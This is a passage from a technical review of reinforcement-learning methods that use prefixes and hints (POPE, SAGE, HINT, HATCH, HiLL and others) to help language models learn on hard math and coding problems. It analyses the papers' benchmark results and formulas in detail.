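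*Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an earlier version of the paper submitted to ICLR 2026, tested how much the choice of prefix matters. It counted a prefix as sufficient if the model reached a success rate of at least 30% over 16 rollouts, instead of requiring a single success. The shortest sufficient prefix gave the best results overall. A random prefix did about as well on the training problems but worse on new hard problems. When every problem came with the first quarter of its solution, the number of unsolved problems fell no faster than with plain GRPO. The paper suggests that a fixed share makes some problems far too easy, and training then concentrates on those.

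### Other ways to encourage exploration

Reinforcement learning has standard ways to make a model try more varied solutions without human help. Qu and colleagues tested three of them on the hard set, and none made noticeably more problems solvable.

An *entropy bonus* rewards the model for being uncertain about its next token. With this bonus and a KL penalty, the share of problems that the model failed in all eight rollouts stayed close to that of plain GRPO. The model's entropy rose sharply early in training and stayed high.

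The second method was to loosen *clipping*, which limits how far an update can raise a token's probability above what it was when the model wrote the rollout. With a limit of 1.2 times, training stops pushing up the probability of a 1% token once it reaches 1.2%. Rare successes contain many improbable tokens, so a looser limit should let the model learn more from each one. But entropy again rose sharply. Qu and colleagues suggest that one or a few updates cannot make an entire rare solution likely. They think the updates instead greatly boost words such as "wait" and "maybe", which almost anything can follow, and make the model's usual choices less likely.

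The third method rewards the model for solving a problem at least once in k attempts. In the version Qu and colleagues used, failed rollouts also receive a reward when another rollout in the group succeeds. With one success among eight rollouts and k = 4, each failure receives 43% as much reward as the success. With k = 8, all eight receive the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish the correct rollout from the failures. If every rollout fails, every reward is zero, as in GRPO. Raising k lowered both the number of problems solved and the average success rate.

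### Ray interference

Qu and colleagues also tested whether skills learned on easier problems would help with the hard ones, by adding 256 problems that the untrained model solved about 30% of the time. The model improved faster on the hard set at first, but then leveled off below what it achieved by training on the hard set alone. Adding problems with a success rate of about 60% gave even worse results.

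Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, an effect that *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) described for reinforcement learning in general. It requires two conditions. First, learning one task must make the model worse at another, which can happen when the tasks share parameters. Second, the model must learn faster from tasks on which it already succeeds, which is typical when it generates its own training data.

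The simplest example has two tasks with success rates J₁ and J₂. Writing a₁ for J₁(1 − J₁) and a₂ for J₂(1 − J₂), the success rates change at these speeds:

speed of J₁ = a₁ × (2a₁ − a₂)

speed of J₂ = a₂ × (2a₂ − a₁)

The subtracted terms are the interference. Suppose the model solves the first task 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Then a₁ is 0.21 and a₂ is about 0.01, so the first success rate rises and the second falls. Under these equations, the second falls to about 0.03% and starts to recover only when the first has reached 99.9%. Even without further interference, climbing to 50% from 0.03% would take more than 25 times as long as from 1%. In experiments with eight tasks, Schaul and colleagues found several such plateaus in a row, each exponentially longer than the one before.

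Supervised learning does not plateau on the same example, because the update towards a correct answer does not shrink when the model is unlikely to give it. The updates in the two kinds of training differ by one factor of the success rate, and the same factor leads STaR to neglect hard problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng et al., 2026) makes the related observation that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards does not maximize the likelihood of correct rollouts.

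To look for the effect in a language model, Qu and colleagues trained one on just two problems. When trained on a hard problem alone, the model often earned no reward until it succeeded by chance, after which it learned quickly. When they added an unrelated easy problem, the model soon mastered the easy problem but took much longer to learn the hard one. A related easy problem did less harm, though Qu and colleagues describe its effect inconsistently, as a slight speed-up in one place and a considerable slowdown in another. The only addition that clearly helped was a guided version of the hard problem, which was about as difficult for the untrained model as the easy problems. In effect, POPE also mixes in easier problems, but these require the same skills as the hard ones.

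The contrast between related and unrelated problems is good evidence of interference, since both take up the same share of training. But it comes from a tiny experiment in which the timing of the first lucky success matters a lot. In larger mixtures, some of the damage may come from training less on the hard problems, which make up only about a fifth of the data when 1,000 easy problems are added to 256 hard ones.

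Dilution cannot easily explain why a model loses abilities it already had. In an ordinary GRPO run described in the earlier version of the paper, the share of problems with no success in 16 rollouts fell at first and then rose. After 150 steps, the model failed on some problems it could solve before training. With POPE, the share of unsolved problems fell throughout.

### Results

Qu and colleagues tested the models without prefixes on the hard set and on two American high school competitions, AIME 2025 and the harder HMMT 2025. Each pair of numbers in the table gives pass@1 and pass@16 in percent.

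| Training | Hard set | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 / 7.4 | 48.1 / 77.3 | 29.1 / 53.0 |
| GRPO, hard problems | 13.6 / 32.9 | 49.6 / 81.4 | 31.0 / 63.8 |
| POPE, hard problems | 15.5 / 42.5 | 53.1 / 82.6 | 37.8 / 67.5 |
| GRPO, with 256 easy problems | 8.2 / 23.8 | 57.2 / 82.5 | 37.2 / 62.8 |
| POPE, with 256 easy problems | 14.3 / 38.9 | 58.8 / 83.9 | 38.1 / 67.2 |
| GRPO, with 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 / 25.1 | 61.9 / 83.8 | 37.0 / 60.1 |
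| POPE, with 1,000 easy problems | 14.0 / 36.4 | 62.0 / 84.3 | 40.5 / 70.4 |
| SFT on full solutions | 2.0 / 12.4 | 33.9 / 64.1 | 24.5 / 48.1 |
| SFT on prefixes with the model's own completions | 5.1 / 24.5 | 38.1 / 77.6 | 30.1 / 50.9 |

Much of the improvement over the untrained model came from GRPO. On the hard set without easy problems, POPE's pass@1 was 14.9 points above the untrained model's, and plain GRPO accounted for 13.0 of those points. POPE made a larger difference to pass@16, where it added 9.6 points to GRPO's 25.5. It therefore helped mainly by increasing the number of problems the model could solve within 16 attempts, and much less by making the model solve them reliably.

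POPE's advantage was largest when the training data included many easy problems. With 1,000 of them, GRPO's pass@1 on the hard set dropped to 2.2%, while POPE's stayed at 14.0%. Going from 256 to 1,000 easy problems cut GRPO's pass@1 by 6.0 points, but its pass@16 rose slightly. The model succeeded less often on hard problems but could still solve about as many in 16 attempts, so interference may not have made fewer problems solvable.

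On the competitions, the choice of baseline matters even more. Qu and colleagues highlight a rise on AIME 2025 from 48% to 58%, but GRPO reached 57.2% on the same mixture without prefixes, so POPE accounts for 1.6 points of the rise. With 1,000 easy problems, it accounts for 0.1 points of a 13.9-point rise. POPE's gains over GRPO were larger on HMMT 2025. With 1,000 easy problems, it beat the untrained model by 11.4 points and GRPO by 3.4 on pass@1, and by 17.4 and 10.3 points respectively on pass@16. Each competition has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and many of these differences amount to a problem or two.

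The hard set consists of training problems, so its scores do not measure how well the models handle new problems of similar difficulty. The earlier version tested this, and POPE outperformed GRPO and SFT on new problems, whether the prefixes came from people or from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

SFT on the full solutions lowered pass@1 on AIME 2025 by 14 points. After several passes through the data, the model had memorized the solutions and its writing had lost its variety. When training stopped earlier, the model could not write reliably in either its own style or the human one. Qu and colleagues also tried LUFFY but could not get it to train stably with human solutions.

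The second SFT method used the same prefixes as POPE. Qu and colleagues had the model complete each prefix, then fine-tuned it on the prefixes followed by their successful completions. Most of the reasoning was therefore the model's own, and the method hurt the model less than SFT on full solutions. It still lowered pass@1 on AIME 2025 by 10 points. Reinforcement learning afterward did almost no better than plain GRPO on the hard set, apparently because SFT had left the model's outputs with too little variety for exploration.

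The earlier version reports better results for this combination. With prefixes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, SFT followed by reinforcement learning solved more of the training problems in eight attempts than POPE did, but POPE did better on new problems.

### Why the skill carries over

When POPE provides a prefix, it trains the model to finish a solution that the model would almost never start on its own. It is not obvious why this should help when the model has no prefix.

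Qu and colleagues explain this by *stitching*. The model is fairly likely to succeed from some of the intermediate states in a solution. The prefix puts the model in such a state, where it can earn rewards and learn to finish the problem. Without the prefix, the model then only has to reach such a state by itself, because it has already learned to continue from there.

Suppose the model reaches a useful state in 1% of its unaided rollouts and succeeds from there 2% of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.02%, and about one in 625 groups of eight rollouts contains a success. If practice with the prefix raises the success rate from that state to 60%, the overall rate becomes 0.6%, and about one group in 21 contains a success. Training on the bare problem can then make the model reach the useful state more often. This would explain why POPE includes each problem both with and without the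 prefix.

POPE's weak point is that the model may never reach the state where the human prefix ends on its own. Learning to continue from there would then be useless, and POPE's fixed prefix does not get shorter as the model improves. Qu and colleagues argue that long reasoning traces make up for this. Reasoning models often check earlier steps, go back and start again, so a rollout that begins from the prefix also visits states nearer the start of the problem. They also define a state by the model's internal representation instead of its exact words, so different texts can lead to nearly the same state. Guided and unguided rollouts can then overlap even if the model never writes the human's prefix.

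They tested this by changing the guided prompts to instruct the model to use the partial solution without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it, and to begin with the next new step. If overlap matters, this should weaken the transfer. The model trained with this instruction did better on problems with prefixes and worse on the same problems without them, as the stitching account predicts.

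Qu and colleagues also compared the two models' unaided work on one problem, which asks for the best upper bound on a sum of n fractions. The prefix proposes numbers that form a geometric sequence with a very small ratio. The model trained with the original instruction considered making some numbers much smaller than others and looked for extreme patterns. The other model set all the numbers equal and tried standard inequalities. Neither used the geometric sequence, so training with the original instruction seems to have taught the model a general direction but not the specific idea.

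The experiment shows that restating the prefix helps the skill carry over, but stitching is not the only possible reason. The earlier version of the paper proposed another, which it called a "gluing mechanism". A reasoning model often begins by restating its input, including the partial solution. The model generates this restatement itself, so GRPO reinforces it when the rollout succeeds. When the model is later given only the problem, it again starts by restating it, and is now more likely to continue with the content of the missing prefix.

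If this is right, the human solution indirectly becomes a training target. GRPO never trains the model on the human's words, but it does train the model on its own paraphrase of them, which should fit its distribution better. The silent instruction removes both the paraphrase and the overlap, so the test cannot separate the two explanations. Letting the model restate the prefix but excluding the restated passages from the gradient could separate them. If the skill still carried over, gluing could not be the main cause.

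The silent instruction also makes guided responses start in the middle of a solution, so they differ more in form from unguided ones. This difference alone could reduce the transfer.

*Reuse your FLOPs*, which shares an author with the POPE paper, offers a third explanation. In its method, PrefixRL, the model also continues from partial solutions (prefixes) without being trained on them. In one experiment, a model trained *only* on problems with prefixes also improved on the same problems without them. Accuracy rose first at the prefix lengths used in training, then at shorter ones and finally with no prefix. When training used only very long prefixes, accuracy without a prefix took much longer to rise, but it had improved somewhat after 800 steps.

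The researchers then tracked which strategies the model used. For one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, as did about 90% of the model's initial guided responses. That 90% share fell steadily during training, while the model more often used a theorem named after Dirichlet, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of responses. Its unguided responses changed in the same way, although it had never trained on the problem without a prefix.

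Gluing cannot easily explain this, because the model moved away from the strategy in the prefixes. The researchers conclude that the two prompts share internal representations, so changing how the model handles one also affects the other. The evidence is keyword counts on two problems, so it shows only that such sharing can occur.

In another experiment, the prompt contained one hard problem with its full solution, followed by a second hard problem for the model to solve. When the two problems required the same strategy, pass@4 reached 63% on the second problem and 60% on the first, which the model had not been asked to solve. Training on the second problem alone brought its pass@4 to only 18%. When the problems were unrelated, the extra solution made little difference. The paper presents this as evidence of shared representations, but gluing would produce the same result if the model restated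 the first solution while working on the second problem.

All three processes may contribute. The experiment with the silent instruction suggests that restating accounts for part of the transfer in POPE, and the keyword counts suggest that something else can also contribute.

### Solutions and instruction following

POPE only works on problems that someone has already solved. Most mathematics collections include solutions, but *Reinforcement Learning With Hints*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that the method is expensive to use in fields where solutions are expensive to obtain.

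PrefixRL avoids this problem by taking prefixes from the model's own rare successes. The researchers chose 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed to solve in 512 attempts, and kept sampling until they had one correct trace for each. They cut three prefixes from each trace, containing between 40% and 80% of its tokens. After training, the model's accuracy on the training problems without prefixes was more than 45 points higher than with the best competing method, SFT on the same traces followed by reinforcement learning. PrefixRL was also about twice as efficient, even counting the computation used to find the traces. But the search becomes impractical when successes are extremely rare, and a problem that the model never solves yields no trace.

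Prefixes from the model itself also have a theoretical advantage. Qu and colleagues prove that adding prefixed problems to the bare ones doesn't change the ideal outcome of training, if the prefixes come from correct traces that the model could learn to write. In their analysis, the number of updates needed grows with the KL divergence between the source of the prefixes and the model. When the source is the model's own correct rollouts, this divergence is log(1/p), where p is the model's probability of solving the problem, and no other source of correct traces has a smaller one. They acknowledge that human solutions may not meet the theorem's condition. In practice, the source may matter less than the theory suggests, since prefixes from Qwen3-4B-Instruct worked about as well for the Llama model as prefixes it wrote itself.

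POPE also requires a model that can understand and build on a partial solution it could not have written. Qu and colleagues credit much of POPE's success to strong instruction following, but they did not compare models that differ in this ability. BREAD's results offer some indirect support for their explanation, since the smaller of its two models gained little from prefixes on the harder problems.

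Some problems are harder still because the model lacks the knowledge to follow the solution. Qu and colleagues expect that a prefix may not be enough for these problems and that the model may have to train on text derived from the solution.

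## SAGE and HINT: hints in words and what happens when they are removed

With a hint in words, the model writes the whole solution itself, including the opening that BREAD and POPE take from an expert. SAGE and HINT give such hints when all of the model's unaided rollouts for a problem fail. When training on the new rollouts, SAGE keeps the hint in the prompt, as POPE does with its prefixes, while HINT removes it.

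### Two updates from the same rollouts

Let x be the problem, h the hint, τ a trace that the model writes with both in its prompt, and A the trace's advantage. Leaving out clipping, the two methods move the model's parameters in these directions:

SAGE: average of A × ∇ log π(τ | x, h)

HINT: average of A × ∇ log π(τ | x)

SAGE's update is on-policy, but its objective is biased because it raises the success rate with the hint, while the developer wants a higher success rate without it.

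HINT's update has the right goal but is off-policy. In principle, the developer could correct for this by multiplying each trace's contribution by

π(τ | x) / π(τ | x, h)

which is e raised to minus the trace's hint reliance. Apart from GRPO's normalization, the weighted update is on average the gradient of the unaided success rate. But if a trace of 1,000 tokens has a hint reliance of 0.05 nats per token, its weight is e^−50, or about two in 10²². The weights average 1 over all the traces the hinted model might write, so nearly every trace counts for nothing and an extremely rare one counts for almost everything. The correction removes the bias, but the variance becomes too large for any realistic number of rollouts. It would also undo much of the benefit of the hint, because the true gradient is tiny on a problem that the model almost never solves unaided.

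A compromise is to correct each token separately. *Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images with the help of code. The method removes the hint from the training prompt and weights each token by its current probability without the hint, divided by its probability with the hint when the model wrote it. Suppose the hint raises the probability of a decisive token from 0.9% to 90%. That token gets 1% of the normal weight in a successful rollout, and GRPO's clipping removes its gradient entirely in a failed one. The model learns least from the tokens that depended most on the hint, much as LUFFY's original weighting gave little weight to the expert's unlikely tokens. Adding hints raised Beacon's average accuracy on 13 benchmarks from 57.1% to 57.6%, or from 57.8% to 59.0% when training also discouraged unnecessary use of code.

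Liao and colleagues, who developed SAGE, directly compared keeping the hint with removing it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 4,500 problems for which an earlier training run had never produced a correct rollout, and measured its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 53.3% |
| GRPO without hints | 54.1% |
| SAGE, with hints removed for the update | 56.5% |
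| SAGE, with hints kept for the update | 59.2% |

Removing the hints reduced the gain over plain GRPO from 5.1 points to 2.4. Both updates therefore carry over to some extent to problems without hints. The comparison covers only one model, and Liao and colleagues describe no correction for the changed prompt, so the result is evidence against simply removing the hints but not against a weighted version like Beacon's.

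### SAGE: raising the level of help

SAGE (Self-hint Aligned GRPO with Privileged Supervision) needs a reference solution for each problem. The model being trained reads the solution and writes the hints itself. It is instructed to write hints at three levels of increasing detail, each building on the one before, without revealing the final answer.

1. The model writes eight rollouts from the problem alone. If any is correct, SAGE uses the group for an ordinary GRPO update.
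2. If all eight fail, the model writes a level 1 hint and then eight new rollouts with the hint in the prompt.
3. If these fail too, SAGE moves to level 2 and then to level 3.
4. SAGE stops at the first level with a correct rollout and trains on that group, keeping the hint in the prompt.

One problem in the paper is to find the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, the condition holds exactly when b + 7 divides 56. Because b is greater than 9, b + 7 is greater than 16, so it must be 28 or 56. The bases are therefore 21 and 49, and their sum is 70.

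- The level 1 hint is to rewrite both numbers as ordinary integers in terms of b and turn the condition into one about a simple linear expression.
- The level 2 hint adds that if b + 7 divides 9b + 7, it also divides any combination of the two in which b cancels.
- The level 3 hint gives the combination, (9b + 7) − 9(b + 7), and says to list the divisors of the resulting constant.

At level 3, the model only has to do a subtraction and check the divisors. Xia and colleagues similarly distinguish advice to try factoring an expression from a hint that writes out the factors, and they expect hints that write out the factors to transfer poorly. SAGE turns to such hints only after weaker ones fail. But unlike BREAD, it never moves back to a weaker level, so a group in which all eight rollouts succeed at level 3 is wasted.

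All eight rollouts in a group share one hint. Liao and colleagues justify this with an inequality: for the same average success rate, fewer groups contain a mix of successes and failures when hints vary in quality than when they are uniform. But this is actually a reason to give each rollout its own hint. Suppose one hint leads to success 10% of the time and another 90% of the time. If SAGE picks one at random for the whole group, the chance of a mixed group is 57%. If each rollout instead received one of the two hints at random, each would succeed half the time, and the chance would be 99.2%. A better reason for sharing a hint is that each rollout's advantage is calculated relative to the others in its group, so with different hints, a rollout could earn a high advantage just for having received the better one.

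Liao and colleagues make this criticism of Scaf-GRPO, an earlier method that adds hinted rollouts to groups of unaided ones. They compared it with SAGE on the same 15,000 problems as LUFFY, and GPT-5.2 wrote Scaf-GRPO's hints. SAGE-Light is a cheaper version of SAGE that raises a problem's hint level by one if the success rate on that problem was below 35% in the previous pass through the data. The scores are averages over the same six benchmarks.

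| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Scaf-GRPO | SAGE-Light | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.8% | 21.9% | 21.5% | 23.0% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.8% | 41.1% | 41.0% | 41.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 65.8% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 68.9% | 70.0% |

SAGE scored 1.2 to 2.0 points higher than GRPO. On Qwen2.5-7B, SAGE took 2.3 times as long to train as GRPO, and SAGE-Light took 1.2 times as long. Each score comes from the best of ten checkpoints, chosen by average score on the same benchmarks, so differences of about a point are hard to interpret.

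The gain was largest for Llama, the weakest model. With GRPO, Llama never produced a correct rollout during training for 40.2% of the problems, and SAGE reduced this share to 30.0%. For Qwen3-4B the share fell only from 1.3% to 1.0%, or about 45 problems, so its gain of 1.3 points must have another source, possibly more frequent practice on problems that GRPO solves too rarely to learn much from. Llama also needed hints for fewer problems as training went on, which suggests that practice with hints improved its performance without them.

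Having the *current* model write the hints also helped. In a longer run on the 4,500 hard problems, all with level 2 hints, the score was 58.3% with hints from the current model, 56.5% with hints from GPT-5 and 55.4% with hints the model had written before training. After half as many steps, the current model's hints had no advantage over GPT-5's. Preparing ten different hints per problem in advance raised the 55.4% score by only 0.9 points, so variety explains only part of the difference. Liao and colleagues attribute the rest to the hints changing as the model improves. A hint that brings the success rate close to one half at the start of training may be too strong later.

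### HINT: ideas instead of partial answers

*HINT* (Helping Ineffective rollouts Navigate Towards effectiveness; Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses shorter and more abstract hints. It distinguishes *answer-hints*, which contain part of a solution, from *meta-hints*, which contain only an idea for finding one. By these definitions, the prefixes in BREAD are answer-hints.

Wang, Han and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B with answer-hints on problems where all its rollouts had failed. The training reward rose quickly, but accuracy on MATH-500, 500 test problems from MATH, stalled at a low level. More detailed hints did not reliably help. They conclude that the model had learned to complete a given path instead of finding its own.

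Part of the gap between reward and accuracy arises simply because the training reward includes the hinted rollouts, so it rises as soon as the prompts become easier. If the model fails on 40% of the problems and a hint lets it succeed in 75% of its rollouts on those, the average reward rises by 0.3 before the model has learned anything. The stalled test accuracy is therefore the informative result, and training reward is a poor measure of progress for any method that gives help during training.

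A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes the meta-hints before training. It receives the problem and the final answer, works out a possible solution, and writes one sentence, ideally under 20 words, stating the insight a student would most likely miss. The sentence may not include any part of the answer or the numbers needed to calculate it. In SAGE, by contrast, the model being trained writes the hints and is given a complete solution.

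In one example, the task is to find a + b for two positive integers a and b. All but 2009 positive integers can be written as ma + nb, where m and n are non-negative integers, and 1776 is one of the exceptions. Without a hint, the model recalled that the number of exceptions is (a − 1)(b − 1)/2 if a and b have no common factor. It then chose 42 and 99, which are both divisible by 3, and answered 141. The meta-hint is a question about how many positive integers cannot be written in this form. With it, the model listed all six possible pairs, removed those with a common factor and used the condition on 1776 to reach 50 and 83, which give the correct answer, 133.

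This is weak evidence that the hint helped, because the unaided attempt already used the formula the hint points to. The model had missed the common factor and the condition on 1776, neither of which is in the hint. The second attempt may have succeeded by chance, or because any reminder would have made the model more careful. If so, the trace has low hint reliance and is still good to train on.

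On the mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 28.4% before training, 39.9% with GRPO, 42.1% with GRPO and meta-hints, and 42.9% with the full HINT method. The reported 14.5-point gain is over the untrained model, and GRPO alone accounts for 11.5 points. Meta-hints add 2.2 and HINT's modified objective adds 0.8. The benefit was larger on the hardest problems in MATH-500, where HINT scored 66.4% and both GRPO and BREAD scored 58.2%. On the easiest problems, BREAD was slightly ahead.

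Most of HINT's own contribution therefore comes from its hints. GRPO with meta-hints also beat LUFFY and BREAD on almost every benchmark, but these methods differ from HINT in more than the kind of help they use. The result is also limited by the training problems, all of which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had solved in four out of four attempts, so the hint writer could solve them reliably. POPE's problems are much harder, and a one-sentence hint written from the answer alone might miss the key idea in their solutions.

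### The affinity score

The first version of the HINT paper is inconsistent about the training prompt. In the text, the prompt is only the original problem, but in the formula it also includes the hint after a failed group. The revised version computes the gradient with the original problem as the prompt and adds a safeguard that weakens updates from groups with low *affinity*.

Affinity measures how far token probabilities have moved since the model wrote the rollouts. Let ℓ be the logarithm of a token's current probability divided by its probability at the time of writing, and let δ be a limit on the size of ℓ, similar to the limit in GRPO's clipping. Then

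EUR = sum of |A| over tokens with |ℓ| ≤ δ, divided by the sum of |A| over all tokens

UC = standard deviation of ℓ among the tokens within the limit, weighted by |A|

affinity = EUR × exp(−2 × UC / δ)

EUR stands for *effective update ratio* and UC for *update consistency*, although a high UC means the updates are inconsistent. With δ at 0.2, an EUR of 0.9 and a UC of 0.05 give an affinity of 0.55, while an EUR of 0.2 and a UC of 0.1 give 0.07. In the experiments, EUR fell to about 0.2 for the methods that used answer-hints or complete expert traces, while HINT's EUR stayed much closer to GRPO's.

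Affinity is useful as a warning sign, but a high value does not mean the model is learning. If the parameters never change and the prompts are the same, every ℓ is zero and the affinity is a perfect 1. Wang, Han and colleagues found that GRPO's affinity was about as high as HINT's, but GRPO scored three points lower.

Because the limit applies to individual tokens, affinity can also be high when the total mismatch is large. If ℓ compares a token's probability without the hint to its probability with it, as Beacon's weights do, then before the first update ℓ equals the negative of the token's hint reliance. The trace of 1,000 tokens with a reliance of 0.05 nats each would stay within the limit at every token and have an affinity of 1, despite its total hint reliance of 50 nats.

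### Reducing the weight of hints

Even when the training prompt contains the hint, too many hinted rollouts can make a model worse at solving problems without hints. *Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with different numbers of hints for each failed problem. Accuracy without hints rose faster at first with several hints than with one, but it later declined, whereas with one hint it kept rising.

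The paper calls the cause *hinted reward shift*. As the model improves, the average size of the advantages from hinted rollouts stays at least as large as that from unaided ones, so the update continues to favor solving problems with hints. The gradients for hinted and unaided rollouts were often almost perpendicular, which means a small step that improves one kind of rollout has almost no immediate effect on the other. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because gradients with billions of components are often nearly perpendicular, especially when they come from a few noisy samples, and the paper gives no comparison with the angle between two sets of unaided rollouts.

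Its method, HATCH (Hint-Annealed Self-Teaching), starts with a strong emphasis on hinted rollouts and reduces it as unaided ones become informative. Let N be the recent share of problems on which all unaided rollouts fail, and M the share with both successes and failures. HATCH multiplies the advantages of hinted rollouts by

β = κ × (N / (N + M))^γ

and limits β to between 0 and 1. The constant κ sets the overall strength. With γ = 5, the value that worked best, halving the fraction N/(N + M) divides β by 32 unless the upper limit applies.

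HATCH also trains the model to write hints, with a reward for hints that improve its success rate and produce traces that remain probable without them. Learning to write hints can interfere with learning to solve problems. If the gradient for hint writing, g_H, has a negative inner product with the gradient for solving problems, g_P, HATCH replaces it with

g_H − (⟨g_H, g_P⟩ / ‖g_P‖²) × g_P

This removes the part of g_H that would undo progress on problem-solving. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks without hints.

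| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| GRPO | 47.6% |
| HATCH with a fixed weight on hinted rollouts | 45.0% |
| HATCH with a weight that falls steadily | 48.3% |
| HATCH without the gradient correction | 51.9% |
| HATCH | 53.8% |

With a fixed weight, training with HATCH's hints scored 2.6 points lower than plain GRPO. HATCH generates four hints for every failed problem and eight rollouts for each hint. If 40 problems in a batch of 128 fail, this gives 1,280 hinted rollouts, compared with 704 unaided rollouts on the other 88 problems. SAGE trains on at most one group per problem, which may explain why its hints did not cause a similar decline. SAGE also tries every problem without a hint first, so it uses fewer hints as the model improves. HATCH's adjustable weight let it benefit from more hints. After 220 steps, accuracy was about 51% with two or four hinted groups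 per problem and 44% with one.

### Hints for software agents

*Hindsight Hint Distillation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies hints to agents that fix bugs and add features in large software projects. Public repositories contain many problem reports with the code changes that resolved them, but no record of the developers' reasoning. An agent may take nearly 100 steps to find the relevant code, edit it and run tests, so the final code change gives little guidance about which steps to take.

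Each round of the method has four stages.

1. The agent attempts each task twice.
2. For failed tasks, another model, DeepSeek-V3, reads the problem report, the correct code change and a shortened record of the failed attempt. It writes a hint of two or three sentences about what the agent misunderstood.
3. The agent starts again with the hint at the end of the problem report.
4. SFT trains the agent on the successful attempts from both stages.

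The researchers compared this with training only on successful unaided attempts and with four other ways of using DeepSeek-V3's help. All models trained on the same set of Python tasks. The table shows the share of tasks solved on the first attempt in SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 Python tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine other languages.

| Model and benchmark | Successful unaided attempts only | Best of the four other methods | Hindsight Hint Distillation |
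|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, Verified | 44.0% | 45.8% | 51.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Verified | 38.0% | 40.0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Multilingual | 18.3% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Multilingual | 16.7% | 18.0% | 18.3% |

On Verified, Qwen2.5-72B scored 8.2 points higher than before this training, and well above the alternatives. In the other three comparisons, the method's advantage over the best alternative was at most 2 points. According to the abstract, the gains were largest on Multilingual, but the gains over training on unaided successes were larger on Verified for both models. With five attempts per task, Qwen2.5-72B solved 70.2% of Verified, the same as with one of the alternatives, so the method mostly made the model's first attempts more reliable.

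Two competing methods solved slightly more of the previously failed tasks during data collection but produced weaker agents. In one, DeepSeek-V3 wrote part of the plan during the attempt, and in the other it chose among the agent's proposed actions at every step. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that both methods pull the traces away from the agent's normal behavior. Giving the same kind of hint midway through an attempt instead of at the start also lowered the scores on Verified, from 51.2% to 47.2% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 42.0% to 41.0% for GLM-4.5-Air. A late hint cannot prevent early mistakes, so this drop is not due only to traces departing from the agent's normal behavior.

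Wang, Li and colleagues describe the hinted traces as fully on-policy. This is true during SFT only if the hint stays in the prompt, and they do not say whether it does. In their example, a user of the data analysis library pandas asks for a new argument called "suffixes", but the developers named it "result_names". The hint gives the agent this name and the default values. If the hint stays in the training prompt, SFT teaches the agent to follow a correction to its instructions, but if the hint is removed, SFT teaches it to ignore the name the user asked for and use one it had no way of knowing.

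## HiLL: measuring how much a solution depends on its hint

SAGE and HINT rely on instructions to stop a hint from revealing too much. HiLL (Hint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), which Xia and colleagues released in April 2026, trains a second model to write the hints. That model gets a higher reward when the solutions written with its hint would also be fairly probable without it.

### Training the hint writer

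The hint writer starts as Qwen3-4B-Instruct and trains alongside the *reasoner*, the model that solves the problems. Each training step runs as follows.

1. The reasoner writes eight rollouts for every problem, without hints.
2. For each problem on which all eight fail, the hint writer receives the problem, one of the failed rollouts and a reference solution. It writes four hints of one to three sentences, which may not contain the answer or any intermediate result.
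3. The reasoner writes eight new rollouts with each valid hint.
4. HiLL scores the hints. If the best one scores above zero, its rollouts replace the failed group.
5. GRPO updates the reasoner, with the hint kept in the training prompt as in SAGE.
6. GRPO also updates the hint writer, treating the four hints as a group and their scores as rewards. A hint that breaks the rules scores −0.2.

The failed rollout lets the hint writer respond to the reasoner's current mistakes. As the reasoner improves, it stops needing hints for some problems, and the hint writer trains on the rest.

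### The two parts of hint reliance

For a trace τ, written for problem x with hint h, hint reliance is

ρ(τ) = log π(τ | x, h) − log π(τ | x)

At 10 nats, the hint has made the trace about 22,000 times more probable.

Let p be the reasoner's success rate without the hint and p_h its success rate with it. Let C be the distribution of its correct traces without the hint, and C_h the same with the hint. Xia and colleagues prove that the average reliance of correct traces written with the hint is

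ρ̄ = log(p_h / p) + KL(C_h ‖ C)

The proof takes three lines. A correct trace τ has probability p_h × C_h(τ) with the hint and p × C(τ) without it. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

ρ(τ) = log(p_h / p) + log C_h(τ) − log C(τ)

Averaging over traces from C_h turns the last two terms into the KL divergence.

The term log(p_h / p) is a lower bound on the measured dependence for any hint that raises the success rate. It applies even if the reasoner writes exactly the solutions it would have written when it succeeded without the hint. A tenfold increase in the success rate adds 2.3 nats. The KL divergence, or *shift*, measures how much the hint changes which correct solutions the reasoner writes. It can in principle be zero, because a hint could make success more common without changing the mix of correct solutions.

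Rejection sampling without a hint causes no shift because the traces come from C itself. But when p = 0.001, it takes an average of 1/p = 1,000 attempts to get one correct trace, compared with two if a hint raises the success rate to one half.

The comparison is closer on easier problems. HiLL spends up to 32 extra rollouts on each failed problem. Without hints, 32 extra rollouts would produce at least one success only 3% of the time at p = 0.001, but 28% of the time at p = 0.01 and 81% at p = 0.05. Problems at p = 0.05 are common among the failures, because a reasoner with a 5% success rate fails eight times in a row about two times in three. For these problems, more sampling would often produce a success without relying on a hint.

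Suppose p = 0.001, p_h = 0.5, and the correct hinted traces have an average reliance of 20 nats. The floor is log 500, or 6.2 nats, which leaves a shift of 13.8 nats. Most of the reliance therefore comes from the reasoner writing different solutions rather than succeeding more often.

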